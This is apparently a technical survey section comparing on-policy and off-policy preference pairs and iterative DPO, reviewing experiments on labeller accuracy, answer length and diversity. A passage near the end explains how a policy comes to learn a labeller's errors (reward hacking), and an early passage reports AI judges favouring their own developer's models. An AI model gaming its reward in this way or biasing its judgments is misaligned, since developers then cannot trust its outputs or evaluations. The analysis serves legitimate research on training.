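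Judge models may also prefer models from their own developer. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tested this on requests that AI agents sent to users, using an OpenAI model as the judge. In 42 pairs, one request came from an OpenAI-based agent and the other from an agent based on another company's model. Human annotators preferred the OpenAI-based requests, and the judge preferred them more strongly. The judge disagreed with an annotator in 8 of 84 comparisons, and favoured the OpenAI-based request in all 8. The sample is small and the task differs from rating chatbot answers, but such a bias could affect public datasets that compare responses from different companies' models. It matters less for on-policy pairs, because the same model wrote both responses.

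Developers can also combine human and AI labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave AI judges nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators and up to eight examples that people had already labelled. People then need to label only part of the data, but their mistakes can spread to many AI labels.

Developers can also have people check only a sample of a judge's decisions. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) estimates how often a DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge agrees with people on Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between chatbot answers. It uses the decisions of three cheaper judges to reduce the number of human labels needed. About 1,970 human labels were enough to estimate the agreement rate within a range 7 percentage points wide, and the estimate stays valid whenever the developer stops collecting labels. If the sample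 size is fixed in advance and agreement is around 70%, an ordinary 95% interval of that width needs only about 660 labels. Both numbers are small compared with the tens of thousands of pairs in a typical dataset, so it is practical to check a judge before using it to label new responses from the policy.

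## Controlled comparisons of on-policy and off-policy pairs

A fair test of on-policy data trains the same starting model twice, once on its own responses and once on other responses, and changes nothing else. In practice, several other things tend to change as well. A comparison should hold these fixed:

- **Prompts.** A public dataset's prompts may resemble the final test more or less closely than the developer's own.
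- **Labeller.** If GPT-4 labels one set and a small reward model labels the other, the result partly measures the labellers.
- **Number of pairs.** More labels reduce error, whoever wrote the responses.
- **Training steps.** Runs that keep sampling new responses often train for longer too.
- **Response quality, where possible.** Another model may simply write better or worse answers.

Quality is the hardest property to match between on-policy and off-policy responses, because a model's own responses are only as good as the model. The way researchers form pairs also matters, because the best and worst of 64 samples usually differ far more than two random samples do. A model therefore learns different things from the two kinds of pair, even if all the responses came from one model.

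Experiments also differ in where their off-policy responses come from. Some compare fresh samples with older samples from the same model, which tests only the gradual shift during training. Others use responses from different models, which adds the initial shift.

### The 2024 experiments: fresh samples against a fixed dataset

Tajwar and colleagues asked whether the benefit of fresh samples depends on how far the best responses are from what the reference model usually writes. They began with a toy problem in which a policy writes sequences of 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and the true reward is known. The reference model rarely wrote the high-reward tokens in one version of the problem and often wrote them in the other. For the same total number of samples, many small batches from recent policies worked better than a few large ones in both versions, but large batches did much less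 harm when the reference model often wrote the high-reward tokens.

They found the same pattern in language models with artificial rewards. When the reward favoured the shortest possible answers, which the reference model rarely wrote, on-policy DPO learned faster than offline DPO and reached a better result. When the reward favoured answers of average length, all the methods did about equally well. On-policy DPO also did best in a third version, in which the researchers cut 95% of the training responses to unusually short lengths so that the dataset no longer resembled the model's outputs.

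Offline DPO used the original labels, while on-policy training used new samples scored by a reward model trained on those labels. This difference probably held on-policy training back. A larger weakness is that most of the tests of sample freshness used reinforcement learning or imitation of high-scoring samples instead of DPO. These include the test on realistic instructions, which used a model with 1.4 billion parameters.

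Tang and colleagues controlled more of the conditions. They used four public datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data, and Chatbot Arena. They relabelled every pair with an 11-billion-parameter preference model and later used the same model to evaluate the results. The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these pairs. The online runs first trained a second preference model on the same pairs, then used it to label fresh samples from the policy. Both used the IPO loss instead of the DPO loss, and policies were compared at equal KL divergence from the SFT model.

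Online training did better at most levels of divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, though the difference was small for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. The researchers tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, so tuning can't explain the result. They then tested five other explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online samples cover more responses | Save all the online pairs, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
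| The offline responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs from the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the SFT model |
| Policies rank responses less accurately than preference models do | Compare each policy's ranking accuracy with its win rate | Little correlation |
| The loss, which compares two responses, is at fault | Imitate the better response only | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
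| The policies are too small | Train policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap shrank slowly |

The shuffling test meets every criterion on the list, because it changed only the order of the pairs and kept the prompts, responses, labels and number of pairs the same. A little shuffling made no difference, but thorough shuffling removed most of the advantage. The coverage of the pooled data therefore can't fully explain the advantage, and it seems to matter that each pair resembles what the policy generates when it trains on that pair.

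This effect may be weaker today. In two of the three tasks where the researchers tested this, shuffled data came closer to matching online training as the policies got larger. It also matched online training when the loss only trained the policy to imitate the better response.

In the second test in the table, the SFT model learned almost nothing from the pairs, even though they came from a far better policy and the most accurate judge had labelled them. This is probably because both responses in each pair were good and the SFT model would rarely have written either. The model therefore learned to prefer one unfamiliar good answer to another, but not how good answers differ from its own.

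Further tests support this reading. Pairs that combined a response from the SFT model with one from a partly trained online policy worked much better than pairs from two later policies. Tang and colleagues conclude that an offline dataset helps most when its responses are close to what the starting model writes.

Their ordinary offline data already met that condition, because they had fine-tuned the SFT model on all the responses in the datasets. The experiment therefore mostly measures the gradual shift. It can't show how much worse a model does when it trains on pairs from unrelated models.

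*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives a constructed example of how badly DPO can fail when the data and policy don't match. In the same setting as Song and colleagues' three-response proof, a policy that gives the unseen third response 90% of the time still minimises the DPO loss. The example proves that such a failure is possible, but doesn't show how often it happens.

### Every order of two rounds

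By the end of 2024, the evidence mostly favoured on-policy pairs. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice ...?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found that whether on-policy data is best depends on the model. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Zephyr-7B and Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters). The Zephyr checkpoint was a version of Mistral 7B with SFT but no preference training.

The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback. For the on-policy pairs, each model answered the same prompts twice. PairRM, a small preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both sets. Each round was one pass over about 61,000 pairs with β = 0.01, and each new round used its own starting checkpoint as the reference model. The researchers ran every order of two rounds and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

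| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

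For Llama, on-policy pairs were better in both rounds. For Zephyr, a single off-policy round did better than two on-policy rounds, and the best result by far came from an off-policy round followed by an on-policy one. Off-policy pairs also looked better for Phi-2, but its scores were all low. With 805 test prompts, chance can move a win rate of 5% by nearly a percentage point, so most of the differences between Phi-2's scores are too small to interpret.

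This experiment held the prompts, final labeller, number of pairs and training length fixed, but it formed the two sets of pairs differently. The standard paired version of UltraFeedback combines the response that GPT-4 scored highest for each prompt with a random one of the other three. PairRM relabelled these pairs, but GPT-4's scoring had already selected them to differ in quality. Each on-policy pair was two samples from one model, with no such selection. The selection by GPT-4 score may therefore explain some of the off-policy advantage for Zephyr and Phi-2. A closer comparison would have sampled four responses from the policy and selected a pair from them in the same way.

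Answer length may also be part of the explanation. Before DPO, Zephyr's answers averaged 824 characters. After one round they averaged 1,903 with off-policy pairs and 1,278 with on-policy pairs, and the best Zephyr model averaged 2,575. Controlling for length doesn't show whether length explains the result, because a fuller answer can also be better. Zephyr probably learned from UltraFeedback to write fuller answers, which it rarely wrote on its own. Llama already averaged 1,924 characters, and off-policy training made its answers shorter.

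### The two-stage account

Sun and colleagues explain their results by dividing preference training into two stages. In the first, preference injection, the model has learned little about the labeller's preferences and rarely writes a good response, so it benefits from pairs that cover a wide range of answers. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the model writes good responses often enough to improve from comparisons between them, and the quality of the data matters more than its diversity. On this account, Llama was in the second stage from the start, Phi-2 stayed in the first throughout, and Zephyr moved to the second after one off-policy round.

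To separate diversity and quality from the question of who wrote the responses, they built a third set of pairs for Zephyr. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered the same prompts twice and PairRM labelled the answers. These responses are off-policy for Zephyr, but each pair comes from a single model, as on-policy pairs do. GPT-4 preferred them to UltraFeedback's chosen responses 58.8% of the time. The gains in Zephyr's win rate were:

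| Source of pairs | First round | Second round, after one on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | +12.7 | +3.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +5.4 | +8.6 |
| Zephyr itself | +5.6 | +12.5 |

In the first round, it made no difference whether Zephyr or Llama had written the pairs. In the second, training on Zephyr's own pairs gave a length-corrected win rate 9.5 points higher than training on UltraFeedback, and training on Llama's pairs gave one 5.6 points higher. Another model's responses therefore provided more than half of the on-policy advantage. The remaining gap of about 4 points could be a real benefit of on-policy data, although the models trained on Zephyr's and Llama's pairs had almost the same win rate before the correction for length.

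The evidence that diversity drives the first stage is weaker. Sun and colleagues measured diversity as the average difference between the log-probabilities a model gives the chosen and rejected responses in each pair. This average varied widely during training on UltraFeedback and stayed near zero for the pairs from Llama. But positive and negative differences cancel in the average, and a large difference can reflect length or quality as easily as diversity. UltraFeedback's pairs also come from several models and differ in quality because of how they were selected, so the experiment can't show which of these properties helped Zephyr.

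Pairs with clearly different responses may also cause less likelihood displacement. When Tajwar and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, the probability of chosen responses rose, but it fell when they trained a smaller model on pairs sampled from a single model. They attribute the different results partly to the greater difference between paired responses in UltraFeedback, but the models also differed in size.

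### A test for choosing the next round's data

Sun and colleagues turned their account into a test, the boundary measurement algorithm, which a developer can run before each round:

1. Take a sample of prompts that have two off-policy responses each. They used 2,000.
2. Sample two responses to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Have the preference model compare each on-policy response with each off-policy one, which gives four comparisons per prompt.
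4. If the off-policy responses win more often, train on the off-policy pairs. Otherwise, train on the policy's own.

They estimate that this costs about 3% as much as one pass of DPO training. These are the shares of comparisons that the policy's own responses won:

| Policy before the round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| After an off-policy round | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
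| After an on-policy round | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.23 |

(The paper defines the score as the off-policy share, but its algorithm and conclusions fit only if the score is the on-policy share.)

The test correctly predicted the better source in eight of these nine cases. The exception was Zephyr after an on-policy round. Its own responses won 58% of the comparisons, but training on UltraFeedback improved it by 8.5 points, while training on its own pairs improved it by only 5.5. When GPT-4 judged the same two sets of responses, it preferred Zephyr's only 46% of the time, so PairRM may have misjudged their quality. The test also correctly predicted the better source in all six cases with Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, for which off-policy pairs always did better, but several of those differences were around half a point, which is too small to be strong evidence.

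In effect, the test measures quality as the labeller judges it, although according to the theory behind the test, diversity matters most in the first stage. The responses in the Llama pairs were better than UltraFeedback's, which had beaten Zephyr's, so the test would very likely have recommended the Llama pairs over Zephyr's own for the first round. Yet the two sets gave the same gain. The test takes few resources and is worth running, but a developer should still train briefly on both kinds of data when the choice matters.

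### Did earlier preference training make the difference?

Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through RLHF at Meta, while Zephyr and Phi-2 had only been through SFT. This could explain why Llama gained so little from UltraFeedback. The best evidence is that after one off-policy round of preference training, Zephyr also gained much more from pairs of its own responses than from more of UltraFeedback. Comparing Zephyr with itself removes differences in architecture and pretraining.

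In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with SFT alone and then ran ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback. The model's length-controlled win rate rose 12 points, from 6.2 to 18.2, whereas the Instruct version gained 3.1 points in Sun and colleagues' experiment. The sizes of the two gains aren't strictly comparable because the labels and training settings differed, but the result makes it unlikely that Llama's architecture or pretraining prevents it from learning from other models' responses.

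But preference training alone isn't enough. Zephyr had also been through preference training after its on-policy round, and it still gained more from UltraFeedback than from its own pairs. The result seems to depend on whether the model already writes better answers than the outside data contain, as Llama did after RLHF. UltraFeedback dates from 2023, so many newer assistants will also write better answers than it contains, and Llama's results are probably a better guide for them than Zephyr's. A direct test would run every order of rounds on two versions of the same model, one with SFT alone and one with RLHF.

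### CroCo: a smaller model as the outside source

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) reached a conclusion more favourable to on-policy data. They translated 20,000 English prompts into six other European languages. EuroLLM-9B answered each prompt 64 times, and a reward model scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen response, and the rejected response was the one whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the prompt's average. They then trained EuroLLM-9B either on a single language or on all seven together.

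On EuroEval, a set of tests of reading, knowledge and language use, on-policy DPO improved EuroLLM-9B in 10 of 14 settings, by up to 3.6 points. The researchers then repeated the procedure with responses from aya-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, and used the resulting pairs to train EuroLLM-9B. The largest gain was 1.7 points, and many results were flat or slightly negative. When they trained on all the languages together, the changes from the starting model were:

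| Language | EuroLLM-9B's own pairs | Pairs from aya-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| German | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| English | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| French | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Italian | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −0.7 |

On-policy pairs did better in five of the seven languages, but their average gain was only 0.4 points, compared with 0.2 for off-policy pairs. The most striking on-policy advantage came from training on Italian alone, where EuroLLM-9B's own pairs raised the score by 3.6 points and aya-3B's lowered it by 0.5. That result is weak evidence because the Italian score is based on only three datasets, and the on-policy gain became a loss of 1.3 points when the other languages were added.

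The on-policy and off-policy runs used the same prompts, reward model, method of forming pairs and training settings, but their responses differed in quality. The off-policy responses came from aya-3B, a much weaker model, with a Danish score of 48.4 compared with EuroLLM-9B's 65.0. The researchers also sampled EuroLLM-9B at a temperature of 0.7 and aya-3B at 0.1, which probably made aya-3B's chosen and rejected responses more alike.

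Zhang, Basirat and Elliott reply that the gap appears whichever model supplies the off-policy data, so the origin of the responses must matter more than their quality. Their results don't support this reply, because they include only one swap, which replaces the stronger model's responses with the weaker model's. The reverse swap, training aya-3B on EuroLLM-9B's responses, would be informative. If aya-3B still did better with its own responses, quality could not be the reason.

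Their other results also suggest that the pairs from aya-3B were of limited use for EuroEval, whichever model trained on them. When aya-3B trained on its own pairs in all the languages, its score rose by less than 0.1 points on average, less than EuroLLM-9B gained from aya-3B's responses. Those pairs did help with open-ended writing, where one AI judge preferred the trained aya-3B to the original in 55% to 66% of comparisons, depending on the language. A test of off-policy pairs on open-ended writing might therefore have shown a clearer difference in either direction.

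The researchers also compared training on pairs sampled once from the starting model with online DPO. On Danish tests, training on the fixed pairs raised EuroLLM-9B's score by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score. They suggest that online training amplified the reward model's errors because the policy kept adapting to the reward model's scores. The online run drew 16 samples per prompt instead of 64 and covered one language, and they call the result only suggestive. It differs from the results of the 2024 experiments, in which fresher samples usually helped.

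### How much of the gap comes from the labeller

On-policy training usually uses a separate preference model to label new responses, while offline DPO does not. Zhang, Zhou and Cai argue that this difference explains part of the on-policy advantage in earlier studies.

The experiment used Anthropic's dialogue dataset and a model with 2.8 billion parameters. A larger reward model was used to provide the true preferences and score the results. Offline DPO trained on a fixed set of preference pairs. Iterative DPO first trained a preference model on those pairs, starting from the same SFT checkpoint. Then, in each of three rounds, it took a new third of the prompts, sampled several responses to each, and trained on the best and worst. The preference model identified the best and worst responses more accurately than the DPO policy's implicit reward did, although both were trained on the same data.

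The researchers then gave offline training the same help. Their method, DP3O, keeps the fixed pairs but adds the preference model's estimate of how likely each label is to be right. By itself, an estimate of 80% would set a target margin of about 1.4, whereas a single hard label always rewards a larger one. DP3O blends the two targets and samples no new responses. The table gives average win rates against the SFT model's answers and the dataset's chosen responses, with correct labels and with some of the labels flipped:

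| Method | Correct labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

With correct labels, DP3O closed half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO without any new responses. The other half may come from on-policy sampling or from pairing the best response with the worst, which was not done in the offline runs. Iterative DPO took 2.7 hours of training, compared with 1.6 for DP3O and 0.9 for offline DPO.

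With 45% of the labels flipped, the order reversed. Offline DPO still won slightly more than half of its comparisons with the SFT model. Iterative DPO won 24% after the first round and 17% after the third, so on-policy training made the model much worse. The preference model was trained on nearly random labels, and each round treated its choices as certain. Picking the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked of several responses probably made the problem worse, because it favours the responses that the preference model misjudges most.

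A labeller that does well on the original dataset can still fail on new responses. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes a small language model that learned to label from an offline dataset and then had trouble distinguishing between the policy's new responses, which were unlike both the chosen and the rejected ones it had learned from. Tang and colleagues had measured the same problem in 2024. Their preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original data.

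Before switching to on-policy pairs, a developer should therefore check the labeller's accuracy on the policy's own responses, and repeat the check as the policy changes. If the labeller does little better than chance on those responses, a fixed dataset with better labels is the safer choice.

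## Experiments with repeated rounds of sampling and labelling

Iterative DPO replaces old preference pairs with pairs built from the current policy's responses. Each round requires more samples and labels, and if the labeller makes the same mistake every time, the policy learns that mistake more thoroughly. Experiments since 2024 have examined how much additional rounds help, how recent the responses need to be, and why the gains stop.

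### One round, step by step

Before the first round, the SFT model is both the current policy $\pi_t$ and the reference model. A round then goes as follows:

1. Choose a batch of prompts.
2. Sample K responses to each prompt from $\pi_t$.
3. Score the responses with a reward model, an AI judge or an automatic check of the answer.
4. Form a pair for each prompt, skipping prompts whose responses all have the same score.
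5. Train on the pairs with the DPO loss to get $\pi_{t+1}$.
6. Test $\pi_{t+1}$ on held-out prompts. If it has improved, choose the next reference model and return to step 1.

A larger K widens the gap between the best and worst scores, with diminishing returns. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average gap is 1.1 standard deviations for K = 2, 2.1 for K = 4, 2.8 for K = 8 and 3.5 for K = 16. A wider gap makes it less likely that the worse response is labelled as the better one. But choosing the extremes also tends to select the responses that the labeller misjudges most. If each score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same variance, on average half of the gap is error, whatever K is.

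When a reward model scores the responses, researchers commonly pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. For mathematics problems with known answers, Lanchantin and colleagues instead paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one. Training on every combination of correct and incorrect responses to a problem made no substantial difference.

Prompts can be new in each round or the same throughout. Zhang, Zhou and Cai used a different third of their prompts in each of three rounds, while Kim and colleagues reused all of theirs. New prompts make it harder for the policy to memorise answers, but dividing a fixed set leaves fewer pairs for each round.

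Reusing old pairs reduces the number of new labels needed, but those pairs become more off-policy with every round. In Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment, mixing early and late pairs removed most of the advantage of online training. Old pairs are still worth keeping if their labels are better than the current labeller can provide, which may be true of carefully checked human labels.

Each round usually continues training from the latest policy. A developer could instead restart from the SFT model and train it on the newest pairs, which discards any damage earlier rounds did to the weights but takes longer. With a fixed reference, both starting points would lead to the same policy if training reached the exact optimum, so the choice matters only because real runs stop before then. The reference model matters even at the optimum, because replacing it with the latest policy each round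 lets the policy move further from the SFT model at the same β.

### The experiments of 2024

Guo and colleagues tested online DPO in early 2024. Their policy was PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. At every step, a larger PaLM 2 model compared two fresh responses to each prompt, in both orders to cancel out position bias. The offline run trained the same SFT model on the human preferences in public datasets. On Reddit summaries, the offline run's win rate against the SFT model fell sharply after about 3,500 steps, while the online run kept improving and overtook it after 4,000. Human raters then compared the best model from each run:

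| Task | Online DPO better | Tie | Offline DPO better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

The two runs differed in their labels as well as in the freshness of their responses. A large model labelled the online pairs, while people labelled the fixed offline dataset. At 128 pairs per step, the online run had also used about 512,000 labelled pairs by step 4,000. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the source and number of its labels rather than from fresh samples.

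In later work, *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges agreed with people more often when scoring responses than when choosing between them. The researchers used the scores as weights in supervised fine-tuning on fresh responses, and the resulting models did better than those trained with Guo and colleagues' method.

Two other projects from 2024, *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, by Xiong, Dong and colleagues, and *RLHF Workflow*, by Dong, Xiong and colleagues, used reward models as labellers. Both found that iterative training did better than offline training. Xiong and colleagues also proposed an algorithm with a separate exploration policy that has to be recomputed after each round. According to Kim and colleagues, the number of rounds this algorithm needs grows with the number of features that describe a response. Zhang, Zhou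 and Cai find it unsurprising that iterative training did better in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, because the reward model had learned from a large outside collection of preferences and the offline run had less preference data to learn from.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, did without an outside labeller. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. In each later round, the model wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each response three times on a scale up to 5. DPO then trained it on the responses with the highest and lowest average scores. GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2:

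| Model | Win rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 9.9% | |
| After one round of DPO | 15.4% | 5.4 points |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 5.1 points |
| After three rounds | 23.0% | 2.5 points |

The second round gained slightly less than the first, even though it used 6,942 pairs and the first used 3,964. Yuan and colleagues expect further rounds to eventually stop helping. The model improved on most kinds of request but not on mathematics and logical reasoning. These win rates aren't corrected for length, so longer answers may account for some of the gains.

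### How often to refresh the responses

Guo and colleagues sampled new responses at every step, while Yuan and colleagues did so only once per round. Lanchantin and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared a range of intervals between rounds of sampling. An automatic checker marked the answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the responses to real chat prompts. The table also includes GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. The first two columns of scores give accuracy, and the last two give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 under two judges.

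| Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | Chat, GPT-4 Turbo judge | Chat, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Never refreshed (offline DPO) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | | |
| 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| 5 | | | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| 1 (online DPO) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| 1 (GRPO) | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

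On mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update. The differences between the refreshed runs could be due to chance, but all of these runs did clearly better than the offline run. On chat prompts, refreshing every 5 or 10 updates came close to fully online training, but refreshing every 100 was too unstable with the settings used. A longer interval lets a developer generate more responses in parallel.

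The offline run used the starting model's own responses, so its lower scores can't be due to another model's style. On chat, though, it may have had fewer distinct pairs than the online run. The chat set had only 1,000 prompts, and 1,500 updates amount to almost 50 passes through them. An online run gets a new pair for each prompt on every pass. If the offline run reused its pairs, it learned from about 1,000, compared with nearly 50,000 online. The mathematics set had more than 250,000 problems, so repetition mattered less there, and the gap in scores was also smaller.

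### New rounds compared with more passes

Kim and colleagues tested their theory of improving coverage in two experiments. In one, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts over five rounds, sampling two responses per prompt in each round and labelling them with a larger reward model. For comparison, fixed-data runs made five passes over the pairs from the first round. Across five repetitions, the on-policy runs kept improving, while the fixed-data runs levelled off early and got worse after the first pass.

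The chat experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used the prompts from UltraFeedback, again with a reward model as labeller. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 32.0% before training. One on-policy round raised it to 39.8%, two to 43.2% and three to 45.4%. Three passes over fixed pairs raised it to 41.3%. Scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed the same or rose slightly in all runs.

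In the summary experiment, the on-policy runs received five times as many labels as the fixed-data runs, whereas the theory compares the two methods with the same number of labelled pairs. A test closer to the theory would sample all five batches from the starting model. Zhang, Zhou and Cai held the total number of prompts equal, but only their iterative runs paired the best and worst of eight responses.

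### Fixed and refreshed reference models

Kim and colleagues also tested the effect of refreshing the reference model. They used REBEL, a relative of DPO that fits differences in implicit reward to differences in a reward model's scores. Ordinary REBEL measures each update from the previous round's policy. Their calibrated version does the same but subtracts part of the implicit reward that the policy has already gained, which limits how far the rounds add up. The table gives length-controlled win rates:

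| Round | DPO, fixed reference | REBEL, refreshed reference | REBEL, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.8 | 40.8 | 39.0 |
| 2 | 43.2 | 43.0 | 42.2 |
| 3 | 45.4 | 43.8 | 42.7 |
| 4 | | 43.6 | 43.9 |
| 5 | | 42.9 | 44.1 |

The ordinary version's score peaked in the third round while the calibrated version's kept rising, as the theory predicts. But the ordinary version's score then fell by less than one point on a test of 805 prompts, so the decline could be chance.

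In the mathematics experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, keeping the reference model fixed during online DPO was riskier than refreshing it. With a fixed reference, responses could suddenly become very short, and the reward on held-out problems then fell. Faster training made this more likely. Lanchantin and colleagues suspect that it happened because the model's responses tended to be either very short or very long.

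The two findings come from different conditions. Kim and colleagues ran at most five rounds on chat prompts and wanted the policy's responses to stay varied. Lanchantin and colleagues refreshed far more often and used an exact checker, so it was less harmful for the policy to concentrate on the highest-reward answers. A developer therefore can't assume either choice is safe, and should track response length and held-out scores with both.

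### Mathematics with checkable answers

Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, first tested a single round. Each model wrote eight solutions to every training problem, and a simple rule or a reward model chose which solutions to pair. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on four tests rose from 56.7% to between 62.2% and 64.0%, depending on how the pairs were chosen. Pairing a random correct solution with a random incorrect one gave 63.0%, so the reward models added little. Llama-3.1-8B barely improved, from 25.4% to at most 26.5%. Self-generated pairs may help little if the model rarely produces good solutions.

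They then ran three rounds with Qwen2.5-7B and updated the reward model each time. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, checked the steps of the policy's newest solutions, and the reward model trained on those judgments. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 64.2 | 71.8 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.4 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 91.5 |
| Gaokao 2023 | 55.6 | 61.6 | 63.4 | 62.6 |
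| Minerva Math | 20.6 | 26.5 | 28.7 | 34.2 |
| Average | 56.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 | 65.8 |

The first round produced two thirds of the total gain, and three quarters of the third round's gain came from one test.

In a final experiment, Tu and colleagues ran six rounds of DPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 8,000 problems, labelling responses by checking the final answer instead of using a reward model. Average accuracy on five harder tests rose from 32.0% to 48.2%. Three other projects that trained the same starting model without SFT, two with reinforcement learning and one with iterative DPO, reached between 47.0% and 48.8%. Iterative DPO can therefore match reinforcement learning at this scale, at least when the labels are exact. However, Tu and colleagues expect it to explore too little to keep improving in long runs.

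### When the labeller can no longer tell responses apart

A labeller becomes less useful as the policy's responses become more alike, even if the labeller doesn't change. Suppose the quality of the responses and the labeller's errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The labeller then picks the better of two random responses 75% of the time. If training halves the spread in quality, this falls to about 65%. When the responses with the highest and lowest scores are paired, error then makes up four fifths of the score gap. From that point on, the policy learns mostly the labeller's errors, which researchers call exploiting the reward model or reward hacking.

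The pair counts in Yuan and colleagues' experiment may be an example. About 5,000 prompts produced 3,964 pairs in the first round of DPO, a yield of 79%, and about 15,000 prompts produced 6,942 pairs in the second, a yield of 46%. Yuan and colleagues discarded prompts whose best and worst responses had the same score, so if ties explain the lower yield, the model had become worse at distinguishing its own responses.

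Updating the labeller is one remedy. In each round, Tu and colleagues used the old and the updated reward model separately to pick the best of 64 solutions from the current policy. The updated model picked a correct solution more often in every round, by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. The improvement is small, but the update required only 7,500 queries to DeepSeek-V3 per round.

Training against a reward model that is reliable on one kind of prompt can also make the model worse on other kinds. When Lanchantin and colleagues ran online DPO on chat prompts alone, accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and mathematics together, with the checker marking the mathematics, raised it to 57.3%. The combined model also did slightly better on chat than the model trained on chat alone. With GPT-4o as the judge, their length-controlled win rates were 65.6% and 62.8%. Anyone who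 runs many rounds on one type of prompt should therefore also test the model on others.

### Growing length

If a labeller favours long answers, the chosen responses tend to be longer than the rejected ones, and the policy learns to write more. In the next round, all the responses are longer, but the labeller still favours the longest among them, so nothing in the loop stops the growth. Lanchantin and colleagues saw responses lengthen over time in their online and semi-online chat runs, so they chose the checkpoint with the highest length-adjusted reward.

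Other remedies change the labels. Guo and colleagues asked their AI judge to prefer shorter answers. This cut the average length from about 120 tokens to about 40, and the answers were still better than the SFT model's. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) extends the self-rewarding method by also training the model's ability to judge. The method chooses the shorter response when two scores are close. It raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.9% to 39.4%. Ordinary self-rewarding training with the same length rule reached 35.5%, so the training in judging accounted for about a quarter of the gain.

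*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* presents a method called DICE that addresses both length and the labeller's errors. After a first round of DPO on human preferences, DICE uses the model's own implicit reward to score its new responses. It adjusts these scores for length until the resulting pairs no longer favour long responses. It also mixes in good human preference pairs from the first round, a technique called replay, so that the policy doesn't depend entirely on its own scores. DICE raised length-controlled win rates by 8.0 points for a Zephyr-based model and 9.4 points for another model. Those gains are for the whole method, so they don't show how much replay contributed.

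### Falling diversity

Repeated training also makes a policy's responses more alike. In the mathematics runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, the entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability, fell substantially whenever they refreshed the responses. It fell less on chat prompts. Adding a loss term to keep entropy up did not work reliably. The offline run showed no fall, but this measurement couldn't have detected one because all the run's responses came from the starting model.

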